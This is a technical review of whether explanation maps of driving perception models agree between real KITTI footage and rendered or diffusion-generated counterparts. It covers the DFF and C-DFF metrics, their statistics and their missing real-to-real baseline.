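# Whether explanations of driving vision models transfer between real and synthetic images

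## Real footage, synthetic footage and explanation maps

A driving perception model is a neural network that turns camera images into outputs a vehicle can act on, such as the outline of the drivable road, the position of the lane lines, a box around each pedestrian, or a steering angle. An explanation map is a heat map over one of these images that weights each region by how much the model's output depended on it. Engineers use these maps to check whether a model finds the road from its surface and edges or from something else that usually appears alongside roads. They now do much of their testing on synthetic images, which are generated by computer. If the maps differ between synthetic and real footage, an engineer who inspects them in simulation learns little about what the model relies on in the street.

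*Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Autonomous Driving* (Atakishiyev, Salameh and colleagues, 2021), a survey of the field, traces the demand for explanations largely to crashes involving automated vehicles, after which consumers and regulators want to know whether a bad decision by the software was the cause.

### Rendered and generated images

*CARLA* (Dosovitskiy, Ros and colleagues, 2017) argues for simulation partly because some tests, such as whether a car brakes when a child runs in front of it, are too dangerous to stage on real roads. Training and testing driving models on real roads also costs more than most research groups can afford, and a single car will not meet enough rare events. Synthetic images have the further advantage of exact labels, because the program that draws a scene already holds the class and distance of whatever appears at each pixel, whereas a person has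 to trace the objects in a photograph by hand.

A synthetic image can be rendered by a graphics engine from a three-dimensional scene, or generated by an image model trained on a large set of pictures.

The main rendered copy of real driving footage is Virtual KITTI, introduced in *Virtual Worlds as Proxy for Multi-Object Tracking Analysis* (2016). It uses the Unity game engine to clone five videos from KITTI, a public collection of video filmed from a car on real roads. The five videos show a crowded urban area, a road leading to a busy intersection, an intersection seen from a stationary camera, a long forest road full of shadows, and a motorway. The positions of the tracked objects were computed from measurements in the real data, and the virtual camera follows the real camera's path. Trees, buildings and side roads had no position data, so they were placed by hand. A KITTI frame and the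 clone's frame with the same number therefore show the same scene from the same camera position, but the cars match more closely than the background. If the two frames' explanation maps differ on a façade or a tree, the difference may come from the hand placement and not from the rendering.

*Virtual KITTI 2* (Cabon, Murray and Humenberger, 2020) kept the geometry and camera paths of the first Virtual KITTI, made the lighting and materials more realistic, and added a second camera. Like the first, it includes versions of each scene in fog, in rain, at other times of day and with the camera turned. How closely results on the clones match those on the real videos depends on the model tested. A vehicle tracker reached an average accuracy of 91.5 per cent on the real videos and 91.2 per cent on the clones, though Cabon and colleagues claim only that suitable tracker settings exist for each pair.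 A network that estimates depth from a single camera did about equally well on the real and cloned versions of the first scene (relative errors of 0.19 and 0.20), but in the second scene its error rose from 0.11 on the real version to 0.23 on the clone. The error was smaller (0.16) on the older, less realistic clone of that scene than on the new one.

CARLA is an open simulator that runs on the Unreal Engine. Users move a virtual car through invented towns and set the weather, traffic and sensors. The first release offered two towns, 18 combinations of light and weather, and a depth value and class label for every pixel. CARLA's streets don't correspond to real ones, so the simulator does not by itself yield matched pairs of real and synthetic images, but it does let users control what changes between images. *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving*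 (2026) used it to make sets of traffic images that differ in only one visual concept, because no existing dataset contained such sets. CARLA can also produce large datasets. SHIFT, which was made with CARLA, has about 2.5 million labelled images and is the largest synthetic driving dataset according to the survey *Synthetic Datasets for Autonomous Driving* (2023).

Generated driving images often come from diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it step by step until a picture remains. An add-on network called ControlNet controls where the cars and kerbs go by making the picture follow a layout, such as the edges or depth map of an existing frame. In *Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception*, Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues (2026) trained ten generators of this kind to produce counterparts of KITTI frames.

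In *Instance-Level Safety-Aware Fidelity of Synthetic Data and Its Calibration*, Cheng, Stöckel and Zhao (2024) made four synthetic versions of each of 90 KITTI images: one redrawn in the style of CARLA, two that ControlNet built from the edges or the depth of the original, and one that the image generator DALL-E 3 produced from a written description. They could not precisely control how many cars appeared in the DALL-E 3 images or where, so those images are no use for comparing explanation maps region by region, even if they show the same sort of scene.

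### Four levels of likeness

Cheng and colleagues also set out what it can mean for a synthetic image to be faithful to reality. A synthetic image passes at a given level if some real image that fits the same scene description is close enough to it, and the levels differ in where one measures the closeness:

- in the pixels, without reference to any model;
- in the internal features, the activations of chosen layers of a particular network;
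- in the outputs of that network;
- in the safety-relevant part of the outputs.

The last level is more lenient than the third. If a generator draws a pedestrian 200 metres away so badly that the model fails to detect her, the outputs for the real and synthetic images differ, but at low speed the difference isn't dangerous. A synthetic image on which the model fails to detect a nearby pedestrian is also faithful if the model fails to detect her in the real image, because a test image is supposed to reproduce the model's failures.

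Cheng and colleagues prove that a real and a synthetic image produce similar outputs when their pixel difference lies within the model's local robustness radius, the distance within which no change to the image moves the output by more than a set amount. Beyond that radius, a synthetic image can look perfect to a person and still produce a different output, as an adversarial example does. This is how they interpret the engineers' saying that "photo-realistic is not real."

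Their measurements bear out that fidelity belongs to an image and a model together. They counted the safety-relevant objects that a detector found in only one of the two images, after choosing the best contrast, brightness and sharpness for each generator. For the detector FCOS the count was 105 with the CARLA-style images and 216 with the edge-guided ones. For the detector SSD300 it was 105 and 107. The same generator was thus twice as bad as its rival for one model and level with it for another. (They treated an object as safety-relevant if it was large enough in the image, which they admit is an oversimplification.)

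All four levels can miss a model that gives the same output based on different evidence. In *Quantifying Fidelity*, Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues (2026) imagine a system that turns 20 degrees left in both versions of a scene, but because of a pedestrian in the real one and a road sign in the synthetic one. Comparing internal features may not reveal the problem either, because that comparison covers every activation, including the many that don't affect the decision. They propose Decisive Feature Fidelity (DFF), the distance between a frozen model's explanation maps for the two images of a matched pair. A frozen model's weights and preprocessing stay fixed while only the images change.

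### How the methods compute a map

Every method assigns weights to regions, but methods differ in how they define an output's dependence on a region. Two methods can therefore give different weights for the same image without either being wrong.

In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) used the input-gradient method to find which pixels need the least change to move the class score the most. They approximated the score near a given image *I* by a linear function, S(*I*) ≈ w·*I* + b, where w is the derivative of the score with respect to the pixels. One backward pass through the network computes w, and the magnitudes of its entries form the map.

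Grad-CAM (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) works further inside the network, usually at the last convolutional layer, where the network represents the image as a stack of small feature maps that each respond to some pattern. The method averages the gradient of the class score over each feature map and uses that average as the map's weight. It then adds up the weighted maps and sets negative totals to zero. The result is specific to one class but coarse, with 14 by 14 cells in the VGG network.

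EigenCAM uses the same layer but no gradients. Bany Muhammad and Yeasin (2020), in *Eigen-CAM*, find the direction in which the layer's output varies most (the first principal component) and display how strongly each location points in that direction. Because the method does not use the class score, the map does not reflect what a region contributed to the prediction, as *Grad-CAM for Visualizing Attention Regions of PCA and SVM Layers* (2025) notes. In two examples from the Eigen-CAM paper, adversarial noise changed the predicted class and the Grad-CAM map, while the EigenCAM map hardly moved. Bany Muhammad and Yeasin count this as robustness. It is only partly useful for comparing real with synthetic footage, because the map can stay the same when the model's decision changes.

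Other methods ignore the model's internals and measure how its output changes when parts of the image are hidden. *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) covers the image with thousands of random masks, runs the model on each masked copy and gives every pixel the average score of the copies in which it was visible. This works for a classifier, which returns one score per class, but a detector returns many boxes, and they shift when the image changes. *Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps* (Petsiuk, Jain and colleagues, 2020) therefore introduces D-RISE, which finds the box in each masked copy that is most similar to the original detection and uses the similarity as the mask's weight. The similarity is the product of the overlap between the two boxes, the similarity of their class probabilities and, where the detector reports it, the confidence that the box contains an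 object. With 5,000 masks, D-RISE took about 70 seconds per image for one common detector and 170 for another.

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced Kernel SHAP, which also switches regions off but divides the credit among them using a rule from game theory. A region's Shapley value is its average effect on the output across every possible order of adding the regions. Calculating the values exactly requires running the model on every combination of regions, which means more than 10¹⁵ runs for 50 regions. Kernel SHAP instead estimates them from a sample of combinations by linear regression. It gives a combination with k of the M regions present the weight (M − 1) / [C(M, k) · k · (M − k)], where C(M, k) is the number of ways to choose k regions from M, so combinations that are nearly empty or nearly complete get the most weight. The estimated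 values and a baseline add up to the model's output. The user must still choose what replaces an absent region, such as a patch in the average colour of its surroundings.

Counterfactual search asks for the smallest change to the image that would change the output. Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues (2026), in *C-DFF*, begin with a copy x′ of the image x and adjust its pixels, step by step, to minimise

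(s(x′) − target)² + w · mean|x′ − x| + λ · TV(x′).

Here s is a single number summarising the output, such as the steering angle, and the target lies a fixed margin away from it. The second term penalises large changes, and the third, total variation, penalises speckle. The counterfactual map is the absolute difference between x′ and x at each pixel, averaged over the colour channels, so it records both where the image had to change and by how much. The search makes the explanations less reliable; in *Mechanism Parity*, Safaei and colleagues describe their explanation module as noisy and sensitive to its settings.

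All of these methods explain a finished model from outside, whereas an inherently interpretable model supplies its explanation through its own computation. In the B-cos networks that Böhle, Singh and colleagues describe in *B-cos Alignment for Inherently Interpretable CNNs and Vision Transformers* (2023), for example, the layers collapse for any given input into a single linear map that reproduces the output exactly. Some writers, including Atakishiyev and colleagues, use "explainable" and "interpretable" interchangeably, but the distinction matters when comparing real and synthetic frames. If a separate explainer gives different maps for the two, either the model or the explainer may be responsible, and a built-in explanation makes that much less uncertain.

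### How researchers score a map

There is no answer key for explanation maps, so researchers score them by indirect measures, which fall into five families.

Faithfulness is how well the highlighted regions match the ones the model relies on. The deletion score measures how fast the model's response falls when removing the highest-weighted pixels first; a faster fall gives a lower, better score. Insertion adds the pixels back instead. Both scores depend on how one removes pixels, and Petsiuk and colleagues warn in *RISE* that the removal can introduce new evidence. For example, they note that a classifier may mistake an oval patch of image on a blank canvas for a balloon.

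Localisation measures assess whether the map's weight falls on the labelled object. The pointing game counts a hit when the highest point of the map lies inside the object's box, and the pixel ratio is the share of positive weight on the object. These measures can conflict with faithfulness. If a classifier recognises a car partly by the road beneath it, a map that correctly highlights the road scores lower on localisation. This conflict remains with synthetic images, although they make localisation easier to measure because every pixel is already labelled.

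Robustness measures how little a map changes when the image changes slightly. Safaei and colleagues review earlier work that found many maps fragile. This complicates any comparison of domains, since the two maps for a matched pair may differ simply because the images are not identical. Complexity measures how much a map concentrates its weight on a few regions. A concentrated map is easier to read but may be wrong.

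The last family of tests checks whether the maps depend on the model's weights. Some popular methods produce much the same map after the weights are scrambled, which means they trace edges in the image and don't explain the model. D-RISE passes this test. When Petsiuk and colleagues randomised the detector's weights, the maps became unintelligible. The test matters more than usual for matched pairs because a real frame and a good clone of it have the same outlines. A method that traces edges would produce nearly identical maps for both and score very well on agreement between the domains.

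### Three senses of transfer

Explanations can "transfer" from synthetic to real images in three senses. The maps may highlight the same places in matched pairs of images. An explanation method may score similarly for faithfulness or robustness on both kinds of image. Or a ranking of explanation methods based on synthetic data may also hold on real data. An engineer who inspects a model in simulation needs the maps to match, but a researcher who uses synthetic images to choose between Grad-CAM and D-RISE needs only the ranking to hold.

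An explanation method can score equally well on a real frame and its rendered match while highlighting different features in each. Suppose a frozen detector finds a woman stepping off a kerb with the same confidence in both frames, but relies on her legs in the real frame and on the hard-edged shadow at her feet in the rendered one. Explanation method A correctly highlights each, and deleting the highlighted pixels ruins the detection equally fast in both frames, so A gets the same score on both.

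Suppose method A highlights the pedestrian's legs in both frames, but in the rendered frame the detector could also find her by the crisp outline of her coat. Deleting her legs from the rendered frame then barely affects the detection, so the faithfulness scores differ between the two frames even though the maps agree.

A second method, B, can be compared with A by averaging each method's deletion scores over many such pairs. If A scores 0.20 and B 0.30 on real frames, and A 0.45 and B 0.60 on rendered ones, both methods do far worse in simulation, but A is still better. If A scores 0.30 and B 0.31 on real frames, and A 0.31 and B 0.30 on rendered ones, the ranking reverses even though neither method's score has changed appreciably and the maps may also match.

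## Comparing explanation maps on matched frames

DFF, the distance between a frozen model's two maps for a matched pair, is the most direct measure of whether explanations carry over from real to synthetic footage. Nearly all published measurements of this kind on driving models come from one group, led from the University of Warwick, which has used KITTI and Virtual KITTI 2 throughout.

### How DFF works

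In *Quantifying Fidelity*, Safaei and colleagues use DFF as an additional condition on synthetic test images. An acceptable image should look like the real one, lead the model to a similar output, and have a DFF below a threshold. The condition makes sense when a test is supposed to reproduce a particular real scene. If an engineer has deliberately moved a pedestrian or added fog, the model should rely on different things, so a large distance between the maps doesn't mean the image is flawed.

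The calculation has five steps. The settings given here are those of *Mechanism Parity*, where Safaei and colleagues describe the search in most detail.

1. Take a matched pair and shrink both images to the size the model accepts. That is 200 by 66 pixels for their steering network and 640 by 384 for YOLOP, a network that marks the drivable area and the lane lines.
2. Run the frozen model on each image and reduce its output to one number: the steering angle or, for YOLOP, the average probability across the image that a pixel belongs to the road (or to a lane line).
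3. For each image separately, run the counterfactual search for a shift of 0.1 in this number. Among the altered versions that achieve at least 80 per cent of the shift, keep the one that changes the image least and compute the map from it.
4. Lay a grid of 16 by 16 cells over each map and average the weights inside each cell, an operation known as average pooling.
5. Subtract one grid from the other, square the 256 differences and take their mean.

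In symbols,

DFF(x_r, x_s; F) = (1/256) · Σₚ (M̃(x_r)ₚ − M̃(x_s)ₚ)²

Here x_r is the real image, x_s is the synthetic one, and F is the frozen model. M̃(x)ₚ is the average weight in cell p of the model's map for image x, and the sum runs over all 256 cells. A DFF of zero means the pooled maps are identical.

The search in the third step starts from the model's prediction for each image, and the sign of that prediction sets the direction of the shift. If the steering network predicts a slight left turn on the real frame and a slight right turn on the synthetic one, the two searches shift the predictions in opposite directions. The real frame's map then shows what would make the car turn less to the left, while the synthetic frame's map shows what would make it turn less to the right.

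The search can also fail. When no altered version moves the output 80 per cent of the way, the program keeps the one that moved it furthest. Failures may be common for steering. In *C-DFF*, which uses a similar search, Safaei and colleagues checked 50 synthetic frames and found that the steering output typically ended 0.40 from its target, against a tolerance of 0.08. The two YOLOP outputs typically ended within 0.01 of theirs.

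Pooling makes the comparison less sensitive to small misalignments. For YOLOP, each cell covers 40 by 24 pixels, so a lane line that is a few pixels off in the synthetic frame will usually fall in the same cell. But a cell of that size can also contain both a distant pedestrian and the road around her, and averaging hides any shift of weight from one to the other. The exact grid size seems to have little effect on the main results. When Safaei and colleagues repeated part of the *Mechanism Parity* analysis with grids from 8 by 8 to 32 by 32, the correlation between DFF and output agreement changed by no more than 0.04.

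Suppose that, on a grid of four cells, the real frame's map is (0.04, 0, 0.02, 0.02) and the synthetic frame's map is (0, 0.04, 0.02, 0.02), so the weight in the first cell has moved to the second. The differences are 0.04, −0.04, 0 and 0. Their squares add up to 0.0032, and dividing by four gives a DFF of 0.0008.

Now suppose instead that the synthetic map is the real map doubled, (0.08, 0, 0.04, 0.04). The squared differences are 0.0016, 0, 0.0004 and 0.0004, and DFF is 0.0006. That is three quarters of the earlier value, although nothing moved and the model depends on the same places in the same proportions. The doubling does mean something: the search had to alter every region twice as much to get the same shift in the output, so the model is less sensitive to the synthetic image. But an engineer who took the high DFF as a sign that the model was relying on a different part of the scene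 would be wrong. (In *Mechanism Parity* Safaei and colleagues repeated their main comparison with the movement of weight alone and got nearly the same correlations.)

The formula also does not account for how far weight moves. If the kerb and the gutter beside it fall in different cells, shifting weight from the kerb to the gutter raises DFF as much as shifting the same amount from the kerb to the sky.

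### Rendered frames

*Quantifying Fidelity*, the first study to use DFF, includes all 2,126 matched pairs from the five videos that Virtual KITTI 2 clones. Safaei and colleagues froze three models: a small steering network trained on public driving footage, and the drivable-area and lane-line parts of YOLOP. The two YOLOP parts share an encoder (the layers that turn an image into features), so the study covers three tasks but only two networks.

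For steering, output agreement was exp(−5·|θ_r − θ_s|), where θ_r and θ_s are the angles in radians predicted on the real and synthetic frames. The score is 1 when the angles are equal and about 0.61 when they differ by 0.1 radians. For the other two tasks, output agreement was the area shared by the two predicted masks divided by the total area they cover together.

One pair of frames from the motorway video shows why DFF is useful. The steering network's angles on the two frames differed by about 1.4 degrees, but DFF was 0.361, when 95 per cent of the calibration pairs scored below 0.087. An engineer who checked only the steering angle would have accepted a frame on which the network's map had changed more than on almost any other. The predicted drivable areas for the same two frames overlapped by 98 per cent, and DFF was 0.541, which is unremarkable for that task (under the 90th percentile).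 Agreement between maps, like agreement between outputs, therefore depends on the model as well as on the images.

These values are hundreds or thousands of times larger than those in the later papers because the explanation method was different. The first study used a search to find a mask, a set of pixels to replace with plausible filler so that the output would change, and averaged the masks from several random starts. The size of the values is hard to interpret. If a mask's values run from 0 to 1, as is usual, a mean squared difference of 0.7 requires the two masks to differ over at least 70 per cent of the image, but the search is supposed to find sparse masks. DFF values from this study are best compared only with one another and within one task.

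Safaei and colleagues then used Spearman's rank correlation to test whether output agreement predicts DFF across pairs. This correlation is 1 if the pairs fall in the same order on both measures and −1 if the orders are opposite. If similar outputs guaranteed similar maps, it would be close to −1, because the pairs with the highest agreement would have the smallest distances. The correlation was −0.208 for steering, −0.088 for the drivable area and 0.133 for lane lines, so output agreement barely predicts which pairs of these images have similar maps.

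The evidence for this is weaker than the number of frames suggests. The study held out 425 pairs for testing, but the 95 per cent interval for steering runs from −0.40 to −0.01. If the pairs were independent, it would have been much narrower, roughly −0.30 to −0.12. Fisher's approximation gives an estimate of how many independent pairs would produce an interval as wide as the one reported. Each end of the interval is converted to z = ½ ln[(1 + r)/(1 − r)], where r is the correlation. On that scale, an interval based on n independent pairs extends about 1.96/√(n − 3) to either side of its middle. The steering interval extends 0.207 to either side, so n is about 93. The intervals for the drivable area (−0.28 to 0.11) and lane lines (−0.08 to 0.33) give about 100 and 89.

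Safaei and colleagues do not say how many pairs they used to compute the intervals. They may have used a subset of about a hundred, or they may have widened the intervals because neighbouring video frames are nearly identical, which would be good practice. Either way, the estimates are only about as precise as those from a hundred independent pairs. The steering correlation is therefore barely distinguishable from zero, and moderate correlations for the other two tasks cannot be ruled out.

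The held-out frames probably did not show new streets either. Safaei and colleagues say they split the 2,126 pairs by scene, with 1,701 for calibration and 425 held out. But 1,701 is 80 per cent of 2,126 to the nearest whole number, and a split by whole videos would match that figure only by chance. It is more likely that each video supplied frames to both sets.

The correlation can also be weak because output agreement varied little across the held-out frames. When one of two quantities hardly varies, small chance differences determine its rank order, so it does not predict the other, even if a large change in the output would always come with a large change in the map. Random variation in the search for the maps also pulls the correlation towards zero. The first study supports the fairly narrow claim that where a model already behaves much the same on the clone as on the real frame, the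 small remaining differences in its output do not show where its map has changed.

### Generated frames

In *Mechanism Parity*, Safaei and colleagues built a benchmark that pairs original KITTI frames with generated images instead of rendered ones. Ten diffusion models, each a ControlNet attached to the image generator SDXL, received the colour-coded class layout of a Virtual KITTI frame and produced a picture meant to match the rendered frame. The benchmark therefore measures how the three models respond to generated copies of Virtual KITTI's images, not to the images themselves. The generated frames can differ from the real ones because they inherit the trees and buildings that Virtual KITTI's makers placed by hand, and because the generator adds its own mistakes.

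One of the ten generators was trained only to reproduce its target image. The other nine were also trained to bring the frozen models' outputs or explanation maps closer to those on real frames, and three of these produced badly degraded images.

Safaei and colleagues sampled the benchmark's 96 real frames from the 950 whose dimensions fitted the generators. Of the sampled frames, 54 come from the crowded urban video, 22 from the road leading to a busy intersection, and 20 from a stationary camera at that intersection. With ten generated versions of each frame and three frozen models, there are 2,880 evaluations. Each map takes about a second on one graphics processor, so the whole comparison takes less than an hour.

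Safaei and colleagues first counted the evaluations in which the synthetic image appears faithful but the explanation has shifted. They ranked evaluations for apparent fidelity by combining their ranks on structural similarity between the generated image and its target (a standard score that compares local brightness, contrast and pattern) and on agreement between the model's outputs for the generated and real frames. They ranked mismatch between the explanation maps by the worse of the ranks for DFF and C-DFF, the version that averages over scene classes. They found 426 such evaluations, or 14.8 per cent: 163 for steering, 116 for the drivable area and 147 for lane lines.

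That figure needs to be compared with the number of such cases chance would produce. When Safaei and colleagues shuffled the mismatch ranks to remove any connection with apparent fidelity, an average of 13.5 per cent of evaluations still met the rule, and 95 per cent of the shuffles gave between 12.6 and 14.3 per cent. The real data contain about 37 more cases than the 389 expected by chance. The excess is statistically significant by this test, but the test seems to treat all 2,880 evaluations as independent, although each group of ten shares a real frame and a model. Safaei and colleagues discarded an earlier test of their correlations because it made this mistake. A shuffle that kept the ten versions of each frame together would probably give a wider range, and the observed 14.8 per cent is only half a point above the present one.

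The use of ranks causes a deeper difficulty, because some maps will always rank as the most mismatched, however closely they match. Even with second photographs of the same streets in place of the generated images, the rule would again pick out about 13.5 per cent, as long as the remaining variation was unrelated to apparent fidelity. The 426 cases are useful as a list of frames for an engineer to inspect, but they do not show that 14.8 per cent of the generated frames change what the model relies on.

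"Faithful" is relative here too. The image-similarity part of the rank compares the generated frame with the Virtual KITTI rendering, so a picture can score well without resembling the photograph. And average output agreement is low: 0.32 for steering, 0.45 for the drivable area and 0.12 for lane lines, each on a scale from 0 to 1. If the steering output is in radians, as in the first study, a score of 0.32 corresponds to a difference of 13 degrees. Safaei and colleagues show one example of a faithful-looking frame with a shifted map for each task, with agreement scores of 0.94, 0.83 and 0.20. The steering example is a convincing case of a similar output with a different map. The lane-line example, at 0.20, stands out only because most of the others are worse. (Rendering does not guarantee better agreement. In *C-DFF*, where the synthetic frames are Virtual KITTI 2's own, Safaei and colleagues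 report an average drivable-area overlap of 0.45 as well.)

The correlations between output agreement and DFF are the stronger part of the benchmark because they use every evaluation and do not depend on a cut-off. Each frame has ten versions, so Safaei and colleagues calculated their intervals by resampling the 96 pairs as whole clusters. The table shows their results beside those of the first study, with 95 per cent intervals in brackets.

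| Task of the frozen model | Rendered, first study | Generated, 96 pairs | Generated, scenes 18 and 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering | −0.21 (−0.40 to −0.01) | +0.22 (+0.10 to +0.34) | −0.07 |
| Drivable area | −0.09 (−0.28 to +0.11) | −0.14 (−0.26 to −0.01) | −0.05 |
| Lane lines | +0.13 (−0.08 to +0.33) | −0.09 (−0.19 to +0.02) | −0.02 |

None of these correlations is close to −1. The steering correlation changes sign between the studies, and both intervals exclude zero. Better output agreement went with slightly closer maps on the rendered frames, but with maps that were further apart on the generated frames. The two studies differ in the kind of synthetic image, the choice of frames and the explanation method, so we can't tell which of these reversed the sign. The three failed generators do not explain the positive correlation, which rises to +0.29 without them. When Safaei and colleagues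 averaged the ten versions and kept one value per pair, it was +0.33. Even then, the two rankings share only about 11 per cent of their variation.

The clustered intervals are probably still too narrow. Their calculation assumes that two frames of the same street are independent, but the 20 frames from the stationary camera show the same intersection with different traffic. A correlation across three streets can also arise from differences between the streets. If the steering network happened to agree best on the street where its maps were least stable, the overall correlation would be positive even if there were none within any single street.

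Safaei and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis on two videos that had not been used to train the generators, scene 18 (the forest road) and scene 20 (the motorway). With 16 pairs from the first and 44 from the second, the correlations were −0.072 for steering, −0.051 for the drivable area and −0.019 for lane lines. All three intervals include zero. They are too narrow because the resampling treated the 600 evaluations per task as independent, but wider intervals would also include zero. The positive steering correlation did not recur, and the relationship was again weak on these different roads, although both videos belong to the same dataset as the first three.

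Safaei and colleagues found that LPIPS, which uses a trained network's features to estimate how different two images look to a person, does not predict DFF well either. Its correlation with DFF was at most 0.22 in absolute value for any of the three tasks. They again compared the generated image with its Virtual KITTI target, not with the photograph, so the result leaves open whether similarity to the real frame would predict DFF better.

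They also measured how much the frozen model's internal features differ between the real and the generated frame, using the convolutional layers of the steering network and a middle layer of YOLOP. This check compares the right two images, and the correlation between the feature difference and DFF was at most 0.20 in absolute value. This result is the best support so far for the argument that comparing all of a network's activations can miss a change in the few that affect the output.

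The correlations were weak with one exception. On scenes 18 and 20, structural similarity to the target had a correlation of −0.405 with DFF for the drivable area, so the maps tended to be closer when the generated picture was closer to its target. Appearance carries some information about the explanation for that task, but almost none for steering (+0.052) or lane lines (−0.006).

These results show only that DFF correlates weakly with other quantities, which would also be true of pure noise. The argument therefore needs separate evidence that DFF rises when a model changes what it relies on. Safaei and colleagues provide some for the steering network, using a copy they trained to follow a planted cue.

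### Thresholds and the missing baseline

A tester needs a threshold to accept or reject synthetic frames by their DFF. In *Quantifying Fidelity*, Safaei and colleagues used the 90th and 95th percentiles of the distances in their calibration set. The thresholds were 0.064 and 0.087 for steering, 0.570 and 0.699 for the drivable area, and 0.582 and 0.736 for lane lines. A new synthetic frame passes if its DFF is below the chosen threshold.

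The calibration distances are measured between real and synthetic frames, so 90 per cent of the calibration pairs pass the first threshold by construction, however good or bad the simulator is. If a worse renderer tripled every distance, the thresholds would also triple, and the same number of frames would pass. The pass rate on held-out frames therefore shows whether they resemble the calibration frames, but not whether the model relies on the same things in simulation as on the road.

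In *C-DFF*, Safaei and colleagues set thresholds for the class-averaged distance on scenes 01, 02 and 06 and tested them on scenes 18 and 20, a forest road and a motorway. For the drivable area, 97 per cent of the held-out pairs passed the 90th-percentile threshold and all of them passed the 95th. These rates are high because the held-out scenes gave smaller distances than the calibration scenes, which does not establish strong agreement between real and synthetic explanations. For steering, the 90th percentile was 0.000406 on the calibration scenes and 0.000436 on the held-out ones, so slightly fewer than 90 per cent passed, about what one would expect if the two sets of scenes were alike.

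Percentile thresholds are fair for comparing sources of synthetic images, since every source is held to the same threshold. In *Mechanism Parity*, the three generators that produced degraded pictures passed the 75th-percentile threshold for steering on 62 to 70 per cent of pairs, while the steadiest of the ten passed on 87 per cent. These figures are useful for ranking the generators, but whether as many as 87 per cent of the steadiest generator's frames should pass depends on how much the maps vary between one real photograph and another.

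In *Quantifying Fidelity*, Safaei and colleagues suggest deriving the threshold from the distances between "matched real pairs", two real images of the same scene. This is the right baseline because it would include all the differences between maps that simulation doesn't cause, such as those due to a slightly different camera position, a passing car, sensor noise, or the randomness of the search. But the thresholds in their experiments come from real-synthetic pairs, and none of the three papers reports a DFF between two real images.

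The nearest substitute is a test of how consistent the search is. In *Mechanism Parity*, Safaei and colleagues explained each of six KITTI frames five times, starting from slightly different copies of the frame. They compared the maps by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two maps have the same pattern, regardless of overall size. The average was 0.905 for steering, 0.960 for the drivable area and 0.968 for lane lines. For two maps of equal overall size, a cosine of 0.905 means that the mean squared difference between them is 2 × (1 − 0.905), or 19 per cent, of the mean squared weight of either. Some of any steering DFF is therefore noise from the search. These figures can't be used to calculate how much, because they are not in the units of DFF and don't include variation between two photographs.

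A second yardstick comes from the control experiment, which included a copy of the steering network retrained in a way that kept it reliant on the road. On identical images, the maps of the original network and this copy differed by an average DFF of 0.00023. The original network's maps for real frames and for the plain generator's versions of them differed by 0.00024. So the average gap between real and generated footage is about as large as the gap between two networks that both steer by the road. The comparison is loose, because the two distances were measured on different images, and one is between models while the other is between domains. Still, it is a reason not to read 0.00024 as a sign that the network uses different evidence in generated frames.

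Without a real-to-real baseline, nobody can tell whether the maps differ because one image is synthetic. Suppose two photographs of the same street, taken moments apart, typically gave a steering DFF of 0.0002. Most of the reported gap would then be ordinary variation, and the explanations would transfer about as well as they could. If the photographs gave 0.00002 instead, the gap would be twelve times the ordinary variation, and an engineer would have good reason to distrust maps made in simulation. Every correlation and pass rate in the three papers is compatible with either case.

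The gap also weakens the case for the use of DFF that Safaei and colleagues recommend. Under their proposal, a high value could be grounds for blocking a piece of simulation evidence or sending it for review, but a low value could not be used to certify it. Not relying on low values is a sensible precaution against false reassurance. However, blocking a frame for a high DFF is justified only if two real images would seldom score as high.

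The missing measurement would take little work. KITTI's car carried a second colour camera about half a metre to the side of the first, so every frame has a matching real image taken from almost the same position. The video from the stationary camera also contains many near-repeats of one view. Virtual KITTI 2 has a matching second camera, 0.53 metres to the right of its first, as Cabon and colleagues describe. Running the search on both cameras in both datasets would show how much a half-metre shift changes the maps in real footage and in rendered footage, in the same units as the distance between real and rendered maps.

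## Which parts of the scene gain or lose weight

DFF gives one number for each pair of frames. A high value means the model's two maps differ, but it doesn't show whether the weight moved from the road to the pavement or from the road to the clouds. In *C-DFF*, Safaei and colleagues therefore average each map over classes of things in the scene before comparing the two, and call the result Concept-Decisive Feature Fidelity (C-DFF).

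### How C-DFF works

Mask2Former, a segmentation model, assigns every pixel one of 19 classes, including road, sidewalk, building, wall, fence, pole, sky and terrain (grass and bare soil). It was trained on Cityscapes, a collection of labelled street photographs, and labels the real and synthetic frames separately. The program then reduces the labels to the same 16 by 16 grid as the counterfactual map, so that every cell has one weight and one class.

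The importance of class k in image x is the average weight of its cells:

c_k(x) = (1 / max(1, A_k(x))) · Σₚ M̃(x)ₚ

The sum runs over the cells labelled k, and A_k(x) is the number of such cells. The maximum in the denominator only prevents division by zero, so a class that is absent from the image has an importance of zero. C-DFF is the mean squared difference between the two lists of 19 importances:

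C-DFF(x_r, x_s; F) = (1/19) · Σₖ (c_k(x_r) − c_k(x_s))²

The signed shift of a class is

Δc_k = c_k(x_s) − c_k(x_r)

A positive shift means that the search had to alter that class more, per cell, in the synthetic frame than in the real one.

Suppose an image is divided into four cells, three of road and one of sky. In the real image, the road cells have weights of 0.04, 0.02 and 0.02, and the sky cell has a weight of 0. In the synthetic image, the road cells have weights of 0, 0.02 and 0.02, and the sky cell has a weight of 0.04. The importance of road, which is the average weight of its cells, falls by 0.013, from 0.027 to 0.013, while that of sky rises by 0.04, from 0. If the other 17 classes stay at zero, C-DFF, the mean squared shift across all 19 classes, is (0.00018 + 0.0016)/19, or about 0.00009.

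Sky gained the 0.04 of weight that road lost, but sky's average rose three times as much as road's fell because sky has one cell and road has three. Sky also accounts for nine tenths of the C-DFF. The imbalance can be much greater on a real grid, where a change of 0.02 in a single cell shifts the average of a two-cell class by 0.01 and that of a 100-cell class by 0.0002.

Movement within a class does not affect C-DFF. If the weight had moved from one road cell to another, DFF would have been the same as before, but C-DFF would have been zero. A class can also gain weight without any other losing it. For example, if the synthetic map were the real map doubled, every class present would gain weight.

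### Shifts on rendered and generated frames

The October 2026 study, *C-DFF*, used the same 2,126 rendered pairs as the first study of DFF. On the held-out forest road and motorway, the 90th percentile of C-DFF was 0.000436 for steering, 0.000167 for the drivable area and 0.0000453 for lane lines. C-DFF separates the three models, as Safaei and colleagues say, but the nearly tenfold gap between steering and lane lines doesn't mean that steering transfers worst, because the search uses different settings and a different output summary for each model. In *Mechanism Parity*, Safaei and colleagues also warn against comparing the size of the distances between models.

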